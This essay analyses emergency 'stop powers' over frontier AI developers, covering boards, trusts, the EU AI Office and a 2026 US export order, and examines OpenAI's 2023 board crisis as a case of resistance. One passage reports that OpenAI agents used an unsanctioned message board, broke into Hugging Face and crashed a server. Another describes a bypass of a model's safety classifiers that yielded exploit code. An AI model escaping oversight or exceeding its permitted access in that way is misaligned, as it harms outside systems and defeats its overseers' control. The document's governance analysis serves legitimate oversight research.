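# Designing emergency oversight powers over AI developers that survive their first use

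## What a stop power is and what counts as surviving its first use

A stop power is the authority to order an AI developer to halt or restrict the training, release or operation of a model in an emergency, or to remove the developer's leadership for that purpose. It matters most for frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A 2026 US government framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, describes as general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. Because the frontier moves as models improve, a company can be a frontier developer one year and not the next.

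A stop order is one use of a stop power, and the holder is the person or body entitled to issue it. Being entitled to order a shutdown is different from being technically able to carry it out. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) point out in *AI Kill Switches* that a cloud company or network operator, rather than the developer, may be the one physically able to shut a system down. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) tried to establish whether legal authority or technical capacity is usually missing. Perez examined 632 recorded AI incidents in which somebody could have stopped the system and nobody did, and judged that legal authority was missing in 506 of them. That share depends on a decision to class deepfakes and similar content as legal failures. For physical harms and for agents (AI systems that act through software tools with little supervision), the missing element was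 more often technical capacity.

### Corporate, regulatory and constitutional powers

Inside a company, the holder of a stop power is a board, a committee of the board, or a trust that chooses the board. OpenAI's nonprofit parent has a Safety and Security Committee. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), commitments that the state's attorney general secured in October 2025 let the committee require safeguards up to and including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. Its remit is wide, and Fortune (2025) gave as examples a system that could help someone make weapons of mass destruction and a chatbot so poorly designed that it damages people's mental health.

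Anthropic's arrangement is less direct. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees with no financial stake. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Nothing in the prospectus lets the trustees order a model offline; they would have to change the board and rely on the new directors to act. A vacancy can also leave the Trust without a working majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026, four of them the Trust's. One of those four was vacant, which left the filled seats evenly split, and the chief executive was entitled to break ties.

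A regulatory stop power belongs to a government agency and can reach every developer in the agency's jurisdiction. The clearest example is Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the unit of the European Commission that enforces the Act against makers of general-purpose models, has been able to request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a milder alternative, in which the provider offers commitments and the Commission may make them binding instead of going further. The United States has no counterpart. Perez examined forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in seven, but no American instrument that lets an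 authority halt a running system. The Commerce Department used an export-control order to force two Anthropic models offline in June 2026.

Constitutional stop powers are those a government gains temporarily by declaring a state of emergency under its constitution or an emergency statute. These powers are broad, but few of their drafters had AI in mind, so it is uncertain how well they fit. Without such a declaration, ordinary law may offer little. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether US officials could cut the electricity to an escaped AI system and concluded that neither federal nor state officials could do so both swiftly and lawfully.

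### From trigger to restart

An order starts from a trigger, the event or finding that permits or requires it. Pre-committed criteria are triggers and responses that the holder has written down and published before any emergency. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, if a model reaches a "Critical" level of capability, the company undertakes to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A holder with several members has to vote, and its rules may require a supermajority, a threshold above one half such as two thirds. The holder may impose the most severe measure at once, or it may follow a staged escalation, a fixed sequence of measures from mild to severe with conditions for moving between steps. An external referee, a body independent of both the developer and the holder, may establish the facts or review the order. The restart condition is what the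 developer must show before it resumes the halted activity.

The holder can err by ordering a stop when there is no emergency (a false stop) or by failing to order one when there is (a missed stop). Missed stops happen even with the simplest equipment. Perez reports that in February 2026, for more than twenty minutes, riders at a station near Boston passed a man trapped at the foot of an escalator, although there was a marked stop button beside them that anyone was free to press. He died ten days later. In about 80 per cent of Perez's 1,213 AI incidents, nobody stopped the system. The figure is less informative about false stops, because the underlying database collects things that went wrong and would seldom include an unnecessary shutdown that only annoyed people.

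Another hazard is counter-mobilisation, which is organised resistance to a stop order by staff, investors, suppliers, customers or politicians. How far it gets depends partly on the order's legitimacy, meaning whether even people who dislike the order accept that whoever gave it was entitled to do so and did so for a proper reason.

### Three tests of survival

A stop power survives its first use if the power still exists afterwards, its holder is still in office, and developers would obey a second order. A power can meet some of these conditions and not others.

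A stop power disappears when a legislature repeals it, a court rules that the law never covered AI models, or shareholders rewrite the company's charter. Some powers are vulnerable to this from the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* warns that executive-branch measures "can be undone as easily as they are made".

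Losing the holder is different, because the rules may not change. After OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, the board still had the right to dismiss a chief executive. But within days Altman was back, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

Whether people would obey a second order is the hardest thing to observe, because usually there hasn't been one. OpenAI's committee offers rare evidence. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice formally requested the delay of a model and had met no pushback. On its face, the committee used a stop power, kept it and used it again. But this was a mild use, because holding back an unreleased model costs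 a company far less than withdrawing one that customers already pay for. Nobody outside the company knows when the delays came, how long they lasted or why the committee wanted them.

A power can survive the reversal of an order. The holder may withdraw an order because the developer has fixed the fault, or a court may strike one down on its particular facts, and neither weakens the power itself. If a power can never lose a case, probably nobody is reviewing its use. Anthropic's models were back worldwide by 1 July 2026, after the company trained a filter against the weakness at issue. That ended the order but left open whether the government could issue another.

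A stop power can also fail in the opposite way, by becoming permanent, so it should count as surviving only if it stays within its original limits. An order may outlast the emergency, or its holder may keep using the threat of another order to control ordinary business. The Center for American Progress argues that this has already begun in the United States, saying the June order turned a voluntary testing framework into a licensing system that is voluntary "in name only". The think tank is a critic of the administration, and access to the models did return within three weeks. Still, OpenAI delayed a release that same month at the government's request, under protest and without any order.

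### Why a fragile power comes late

Survival affects the first order as well as later ones, because a holder who expects to lose the power by using it has a reason to wait. A simple rule makes the effect visible. Let p be the chance that the emergency is real, B the loss averted if it is, C the cost of stopping, V the value of holding the power later, and s the chance that the power survives its use. A holder who stops pays C and keeps the power with probability s, which is worth sV − C. A holder who waits keeps the power but expects to lose pB, which is worth V − pB. Stopping is the better choice when

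pB > C + (1 − s)V

Suppose B = 100, C = 5 and V = 40. With a sturdy power, s = 0.9, the right-hand side is 5 + 4, and the holder acts once p is above 9 per cent. With a fragile one, s = 0.2, it is 5 + 32, and the holder does not act until p is above 37 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured s for any real stop power, but the direction of the effect does not depend on the values chosen.

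How much harm waiting does depends on how quickly the evidence builds. OpenAI's agents were using an unsanctioned message board from 12 May 2026, in the months before they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Staff linked suspicious activity to the company's own evaluation on 27 June and advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server, and on 7 July the company resumed its cyber evaluations. OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. It is not public whether its committee knew of the earlier signs, but the evidence could easily have met a 9 per cent threshold weeks before it met a 37 per cent one.

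The rule treats s as one number, but the chance of survival may well depend on whether the emergency proves real. If that chance is r after a justified stop and f after a false one, the holder should act when p exceeds [C + (1 − f)V] / [B + (r − f)V]. In the fragile case, r and f are both 0.2 and the threshold is 37 per cent. Raising r alone to 0.9 lowers the threshold to about 29 per cent, while raising f alone to 0.9 lowers it to 12.5 per cent. Raising f has the larger effect because a holder who acts on modest probabilities is usually wrong. At a probability of 9 per cent, about ten stops in eleven would be false. A designer who wants early action should therefore worry most about what happens to the holder after an honest mistake. Survival after a false stop is also harder to arrange, since a stop that works tends to remove the proof that it was needed, and a justified order can look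 like a false one.

A holder's private interests can raise the threshold further. A director who enjoys the position or fears lawsuits will act as though V were larger than it is for the public.

### The case for a power that works once

One respectable view is that a stop power need not survive its first use. If a board or an agency averts a catastrophe and loses its power as a result, the power has served its purpose. On this view V is close to zero, and the threshold for acting in the example is 5 per cent however fragile the power is. A large enough catastrophe also justifies using a fragile power at a low threshold. With B at 1,000 and the other numbers unchanged, that threshold is 3.7 per cent. The rule also assumes that a holder who waits will still have a power worth holding. If an unstopped catastrophe would destroy the power's value too, the fragile threshold in the original example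 drops from 37 to about 26 per cent.

The disagreement depends on how many emergencies there will be. V is mostly the value of averting later catastrophes, so if those could be as large as the present one, V grows along with B. With B at 1,000 and V at 400, the fragile threshold is back above 32 per cent. Perez argues that failure is normal in complex, tightly coupled systems, and the record of 2026 offers some support, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. If emergencies recur, one-shot powers look like a poor choice. But the objection does hold against a holder that faces a real emergency and declines to act only to keep the power intact.

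### Who holds a stop power in December 2026

Most existing powers are new and have been used little. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, treats this as the first such remark in connection with actual incidents. The legal basis of the American order remains unpublished, but Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks the export regulations are the most likely source. In Asia, Perez found public powers in China, South Korea and Vietnam. Britain has no AI statute that could contain such a power, and its government rejected calls for a kill switch in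 September, according to Hale (2026) in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*. Bills in the US Congress would give such powers to new holders, but none is law.

| Holder | Whom it reaches | What it may order |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI | Safeguards, up to halting a release |
| Board of OpenAI's nonprofit | OpenAI | Removal of the company's directors |
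| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Anthropic | Removal of the directors it elects, a majority of the board |
| European Commission, through the AI Office | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model |
| US Commerce Department | Developers under export controls, scope disputed | Suspension of foreign nationals' access |
| Chinese internet regulators | Providers of generative and human-like AI services | Suspension of a service |
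| South Korean central agencies | Developers, providers and users | Emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to life or body |
| Vietnamese state agencies | Developers and providers | Temporary suspension or recall after a serious incident |

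## Working out who could defeat a stop order

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff, executives and largest investor reversed the board's dismissal of the chief executive within five days. Testimony and court exhibits made public in 2025 and 2026 probably make this the best-documented case of organised resistance to an AI company's overseers.

The board removed Sam Altman but did not order a halt to any model. Training continued and ChatGPT stayed online. Strictly speaking, the dismissal was not a stop order, because the directors did not remove him in order to stop something. The case is useful mainly because it shows who can resist a board and how quickly they can do it.

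### From Thursday night to Tuesday night

OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its board had six members. Three worked for the company: Altman, the president and board chair Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three held no equity: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. The bylaws let a majority remove any director by written consent, without warning or a meeting. Removing Altman therefore took four votes, those of Sutskever and all three outsiders.

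Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that the four signed the dismissal on Thursday 16 November and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive. They told her that night.

The board told Altman of his removal at noon Pacific time on Friday. Murati had phoned Microsoft 10 to 15 minutes earlier, according to court exhibits that the technology outlet GeekWire reviewed. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI but had no board seat. OpenAI (2023) publicly said the reason was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example. Brockman lost his position as chair and was supposed to keep his job, but he resigned within hours, as did the head of research, Jakub Pachocki, and a handful of other researchers. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott,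 wrote to colleagues that a "whole horde" of employees were saying they would follow.

On Saturday Microsoft's lawyers created a new subsidiary. By 8:25 that evening Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had told Altman that the papers were ready to file on Monday morning. On Sunday the directors refused to take Altman back and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider who had co-founded the video site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft would hire Altman and key members of his team.

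The staff letter came on Monday. Eventually 745 of about 770 employees signed it, threatening to move to the Microsoft subsidiary unless the board resigned. Murati's name came first. Sutskever also signed and publicly apologised for his part in the dismissal. Many signatories had money at stake, because the investment firm Thrive Capital was leading a purchase of employees' shares at a valuation of $86 billion, and Altman's removal had put the sale in doubt.

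On Tuesday, Altman discussed candidates for a new board by text with Nadella, Scott and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* reports that there were 14 candidates and that the Microsoft group vetoed at least two. GeekWire reported from the trial that Nadella testified he had objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that the board could have ignored him.

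OpenAI announced the settlement late that night, by then 22 November on the East Coast. Altman returned as chief executive, but neither he nor Brockman regained a board seat. Bret Taylor, a former head of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, only D'Angelo stayed. Altman accepted an independent review of the events, and Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. In a message that OpenAI later published, Altman told staff that the company had lost no employees or customers.

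### What the later evidence changed

Most of the new material comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. It should be read with care because Musk's lawyers chose many of the exhibits to support his claims. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership With OpenAI* reported that Musk alleged Microsoft helped engineer a "coup". Nadella denied demanding Altman's reinstatement. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026 and that Musk said he would appeal.

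The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to review the dismissal, interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the dismissal resulted from a loss of trust between the previous directors and Altman, not from concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. Many people had at first taken it for a dispute about safety or the speed of development. The two directors who supervised the review, Taylor and Summers, owed their seats to the settlement, and OpenAI released only the summary.

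The directors' evidence agrees with much of this. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" but a pattern in Altman's honesty and in his resistance to oversight, according to Fortune (2026). But Field lists the company's safety processes among the subjects on which Altman had allegedly misled the board. Toner and McCauley also testified that they first learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media. The directors' complaint seems to have been that they could not rely on anything Altman told them, including what he said about safety.

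Sutskever's part also looks different in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn evidence of October 2025. He said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly" with Altman. He wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, and most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He passed on a claim about Altman's departure from an earlier employer, which Murati had heard from the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people the memo named. He kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

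He reversed his position on the Monday without changing his mind about Altman. He told the court that he feared the turmoil would destroy the company and called his support for reinstatement "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026). He held about $4 billion in vested shares at the time, according to *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026). He denied under oath that he had worried about losing them, but nobody can check this.

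The most useful admission in the deposition for anyone designing a stop power is that Sutskever had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way". WilmerHale likewise found that the directors did not foresee that they would destabilise the company. They had prepared a case against Altman but apparently had not estimated who would take his side.

### How far the case applies to halting a model

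Dismissing a popular chief executive creates an opponent with a personal grievance, free time and many contacts. An order to pause a training run leaves the chief executive in post, where he or she may carry it out or obstruct it from inside. A pause also need not threaten the value of everyone's shares. For both reasons, a board might expect less resistance to a halt than OpenAI's directors met.

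Other differences would make a stop order easier to defeat. Customers stayed out of the 2023 fight because their service continued, but a board that withdrew a widely used model would bring them into it. Staff who left after a halt could resume the halted work at a competitor, since a board's order binds only its own company. This is less of a risk for a regulator with power over every developer in its territory.

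OpenAI's directors had the power to stop the company's work on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* recounts that Toner was asked about this power on stage less than two months before the dismissal and gave no clear answer. The board never used that power, so nobody knows whether 745 people would have signed a letter opposing an order to stop a training run.

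### Why nearly everyone signed

Resigning alone in protest is expensive and achieves little. Leaving with all one's colleagues for a similar job costs much less, and the threat of it does far more harm to the employer. A simple comparison brings out what a rival's job offer does. Let E be the value of an employee's stake if the company survives, q the chance that it collapses, and M what another employer would pay to replace that stake. On money alone, leaving is the better choice when

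M > (1 − q)E, or equivalently q > 1 − M/E

If outside offers would replace half of E, an employee is better off leaving only if they think collapse is more likely than not. If a rival would replace all of E, any chance of collapse is enough. The chance of collapse, q, rises with each colleague who threatens to leave, which can push the next person past their own threshold.

Microsoft was ready to come close to full replacement. Nadella confirmed in a deposition that the company had estimated that absorbing OpenAI's team, including unvested equity, would cost roughly $25 billion. At the trial he acknowledged an offer of up to $29 billion, according to *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman* (Atkins, 2026). It is unclear how much of this the staff knew when they signed, but they did know that they could move to Microsoft together.

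Loyalty and anger, not money, started the revolt, since Pachocki and others quit on Friday, before Microsoft had offered anything. Microsoft's offer then let more cautious people join. Employees could also watch their numbers grow as hundreds posted hearts and the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" online.

The people resisting Altman's removal communicated far better than the board did. The directors had chosen Murati as interim chief executive to carry out their decision, but between Sunday evening and Monday morning she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages about how to get him back. She still held the post when the exchange began. Early on Monday she wrote to Scott at Microsoft that they were "close to having the board resign".

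### Would changing one thing have been enough?

Had the sale of employees' shares at an $86 billion valuation closed a month earlier, staff would have had less money at stake that week. But the first people to resign had no job offer, and employees with cash in the bank can afford to leave. An earlier sale alone would probably have reduced the number of signatures without changing the result. The board could not have guaranteed the sale, because Thrive was providing the money.

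Removing Microsoft's offer to hire everyone at OpenAI would have come closest to changing the outcome. Without it, 745 people would have been threatening to scatter across the industry or to wait while Altman raised money for a new company. That would have taken weeks, giving the directors time to explain themselves. But another backer might well have appeared. Nadella testified that he wanted to keep the team from founding a competitor or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. A slower collapse of OpenAI would also hardly have been a victory for its board.

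*Dependence on one cloud supplier.* OpenAI ran on Microsoft's computers and had no substitute of similar size. However, GeekWire's account of the exhibits contains no threat to switch them off, and a second supplier would not have stopped anyone from signing the letter. The dependence mattered indirectly, because OpenAI could not carry on without Microsoft, which could plausibly manage alone with its machines, its licence to OpenAI's technology and soon, perhaps, OpenAI's staff. OpenAI has since spread its computing across several providers.

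The directors had 52 pages of material but published only one phrase of explanation, and no evidence. Lightcap then told staff that the decision had nothing to do with "malfeasance" or with safety practices, and Shear ruled out a specific disagreement on safety. Platformer judged at the time that these statements together all but exonerated Altman. Even people whom the board needed did not know its reasons. Nadella testified that he "never got clarity", and Shear threatened to resign unless the directors produced evidence, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

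Publishing the memo might have made some employees hesitate and kept Microsoft neutral for a few days. It would also have exposed Murati as the main source, and much of the memo was hearsay that Altman's allies could have disputed. Platformer thought the board would have lost even if it had communicated well.

The directors had not prepared a successor, and Murati had less than a day's notice. Toner testified that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how far her own complaints had contributed to the decision. She said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Murati had told the directors that she would not stay on unless they could legitimise what they had done. They replaced her after two days, and staff added that to the grievances in their letter. At least two other candidates reportedly declined the job.

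That weekend the directors held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever recalled Toner as the most supportive of the idea. The Marketing AI Institute reported that Toner called this false, denying both that she arranged the call and that the other directors favoured a merger. On either account, the board was still looking for someone to run the company after it had dismissed its chief executive. A merger would probably also have needed Microsoft's consent, because a 2019 agreement gave Microsoft approval rights over mergers.

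A committed successor would not have kept Altman's closest allies, but might have kept many others. The most effective step the board could have taken itself was probably to combine two changes by choosing a successor who had agreed in advance to serve and who would explain publicly why the dismissal was necessary. Murati could have done both. None of the five changes looks sufficient alone, though one case is not enough to be sure.

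### Mapping resistance before an order

The holder of an emergency power can work out in advance who could defeat a stop order, which OpenAI's directors failed to do. The holder should do this separately for each kind of order, because dismissing an executive and withdrawing a product provoke different people.

1. List everyone whose cooperation the order needs and everyone who could replace or outvote the holder. Include the holder's own members.
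2. Write down what each group can withhold, or offer to others, and what that would cost. Votes are a poor guide: Microsoft had none.
3. Estimate in hours how soon each group can act and how soon the holder could answer it.
4. Name a measure that would weaken each group's leverage, and find out who controls that measure.
5. Go through the list again in pairs. OpenAI's staff and Microsoft were each far more dangerous to the board because of the other.

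Filled in for OpenAI in November 2023, the map looks like this. The last column is a judgement about what might have helped.

| Group | Leverage | Speed | What might have neutralised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Brockman | Loyalty of staff and investors; ability to start or join a rival | Hours | A hearing before the decision; agreed terms of departure |
| Senior executives, above all Murati | Day-to-day control; power to vouch for the board's reasons or disown them | One to three days | A successor's firm commitment to serve and to explain the decision |
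| Other staff | Mass resignation | First exits in hours, the letter in three days | Protection for equity; early evidence; a dated promise of independent review |
| Microsoft as investor and employer | Jobs for everyone; a licence to the technology | Subsidiary ready in about a day and a half | Contract terms against mass hiring after a board decision; a named contact on the board |
| Microsoft as cloud supplier | Nearly all of OpenAI's computing power | Immediate, but no known threat | A second supplier; guaranteed supply during a dispute |
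| Thrive and other investors | The $86 billion share sale; future funding | Days | Sale terms that survive a change of chief executive |
| Sutskever as a director | One vote; standing among researchers | Three days | Checking the evidence before voting; agreeing beforehand how to meet a threat of collapse |
| Customers | Moving to competitors | Took no part | Uninterrupted service |

Some of the measures in the table would be hard to obtain. An investor has little reason to promise not to hire a company's staff, and competition law may forbid such a promise. Guaranteed computing supply is a more ordinary contract term.

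The row for Sutskever is easy to leave out because holders tend to look for opponents outside their own group. On 16 November, the four needed every vote, including his. By Monday, Altman and Brockman were off the board, and the other three had a majority of the four remaining seats without him. The board therefore never lost its legal authority, and its members gave up their seats because they had no workable company left to govern.

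Timing is the hardest part of using such a map. *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023) reports that governance specialists faulted the directors for surprising investors and for acting without the board's chair. WilmerHale also noted the lack of notice to important stakeholders. But the chair was Altman's ally and resigned over the dismissal, and a day's warning would have given Microsoft another day to prepare. A holder who consults potential resisters just before an order helps them organise. The holder can avoid this by settling as many of the measures as possible before a crisis, as standing contract terms and succession plans that apply to any crisis and so reveal nothing about a particular one.

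### Whether the resistance corrected a mistake

The staff and investors have a serious defence, and later evidence has strengthened it. The directors acted quickly, relied largely on second-hand information and gave Altman no chance to answer. WilmerHale found that the directors had not made a full inquiry and that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". Sutskever, who wanted Altman gone, agreed that the process was rushed and told the court that the board had taken poor legal advice. On this view, a small group was about to ruin a valuable company for reasons it could not or would not state, and the people who knew the company best stopped it. The signatories wrote that the process had "undermined our mission and company".

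The directors reply first that their duty was to the nonprofit's mission, not to the value of anyone's shares. In their Sunday statement they said that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". A board in that position can hardly wait for proof when the chief executive controls the evidence. WilmerHale also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion and that their public statement accurately described their reasons. Their two main informants have not withdrawn the substance of their complaints. Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). She described her concerns as entirely about management, however. Sutskever still defended the reason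 for the dismissal in 2026.

Toner took the argument from duty furthest. When executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be contrary to its mission, she replied, according to Sutskever, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She was right in principle, since a company founded to make AI safe might one day do more good by closing. But it was a poor answer to people who had not heard of any danger that would justify closing. Sutskever accepted that closing could serve the mission in some circumstances, but he was sure that it would not in these.

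The defence of those who resisted the board is convincing about the board's methods but weaker about its decision. Nearly all the signatories acted without having seen the memo, so they did not know the board's reasoning and could not have been correcting it. Many also stood to lose money if Altman stayed away. Their pressure would have worked just as well against a board with excellent reasons that it had to keep confidential for a week. The review that examined the board's reasons did not report until March 2024, more than three months after the directors it might have vindicated had left.

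## Giving the power a legal basis that fits its use

OpenAI's directors had an undisputed legal right to dismiss Altman, but he was reinstated within five days. Anthropic obeyed within hours when the US Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June 2026, though the department's legal right to do so was doubtful. A stop order can therefore work once even if its legal basis is weak. The legal basis matters later, when somebody challenges the order in court or the holder of the power wants to issue another.

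The June order relied on a borrowed power, one that a legislature or a company's founders granted for some other purpose. A purpose-built power is one they granted for stopping AI development or deployment.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, ran behind classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests for dangerous help, such as help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

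The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it required the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, the company withdrew both models from everyone. Its older models stayed online. Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* describes developers whose automated work stopped mid-task and companies that hurried to switch to competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones.

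On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group of US organisations. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

Anthropic gave several things in return. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier that blocks the technique at issue in over 99 per cent of cases but interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company also promised the government early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, prompt warning of significant safeguard failures, computing power and staff for joint research, and help in writing a voluntary industry standard. Lutnick's letter of 26 June recorded a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic presented its promises as a mixture of existing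 work and its own new proposals, so it is unclear which the department had demanded.

### Two accounts of the same bypass

The fullest version of the government's case comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI. As Rozenshtein summarises it, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government showed officials a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable, and he called the export order a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic has confirmed that Amazon researchers reported the bypass. This makes the account somewhat more credible, since Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

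Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. After two more weeks of testing, it reported that every model it tried, including its small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that Fable 5 had written. It also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. Anthropic argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

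Both accounts have gaps. Anthropic first said only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, and mentioned the exploit code in its later statement. The company did not answer in either statement the charge that it had refused to fix the fault when asked, although it had a fix within three weeks. The government disclosed no specific national-security finding, as Perez notes, and CAISI's reported opinion is hard to reconcile with talk of a cyber weapon.

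More evidence might not have ended the argument, because the two sides were applying different tests. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes an incremental-risk test from a capability-based one. Under the incremental-risk test, a government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something unavailable elsewhere, while under the capability-based test a dangerous capability is enough, even if others offer it. Anthropic's comparison with other models nearly settles the matter under the first test but is irrelevant under the second. Hoefer thinks a group of cybersecurity experts who wrote to the government urging it to reverse the order shared Anthropic's view of incremental risk. There is also a serious argument for the capability-based test, since nobody can take back a capability that has already spread. But that test would cover nearly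 every frontier model, and in June the government restricted only Anthropic's.

### How a letter became a worldwide withdrawal

The Commerce Department has never published its letter, but Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* analyzes that text. The whole order was lawful only if all of the following were true.

1. The department could impose a licence requirement by private letter. Under the Export Administration Regulations, its Bureau of Industry and Security may notify a company in writing that a particular export now needs a licence. This "is informed" letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.
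2. The provisions it cited covered the case. One was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which deals with military-intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other was 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
3. Dealing with a foreigner on American soil could count as exporting. The deemed-export rule, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), says that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States is an export to that person's country.
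4. Letting somebody use a hosted model "released" its technology to them.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly used private letters of this kind to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually for specific customers, but calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented. The order fits § 744.22 poorly because that provision concerns a short list of countries, and the order also applied to Canadians and Britons. The department also did not explain which military-intelligence use it had in mind. The interim-controls provision suits the subject better, but it does not settle whether using a model is an export.

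That last point is the weakest. When someone uses a hosted model, they send a prompt to the company's servers and get back an answer, but the model's weights, the numbers produced by training, stay on the servers. The Bureau said in 2016 that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access alone is not one, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. It also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, although a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote access, which would have been largely unnecessary if the law already covered it.

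The department has two replies. The first is that access may in effect hand over the technology, because a foreign laboratory can question a model millions of times and train its own system on the answers. This practice is known as distillation, and Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do it. *Harvard Law Review* responds that laborious reconstruction doesn't turn object code into a release, so it is hard to see why distillation should do so for a model. The second reply, which Rozenshtein suggests, is that a model's answers are themselves "technology" when they contain information needed to build controlled items such as hacking tools. Users clearly receive the answers, but the department's letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not mention any category of answers.

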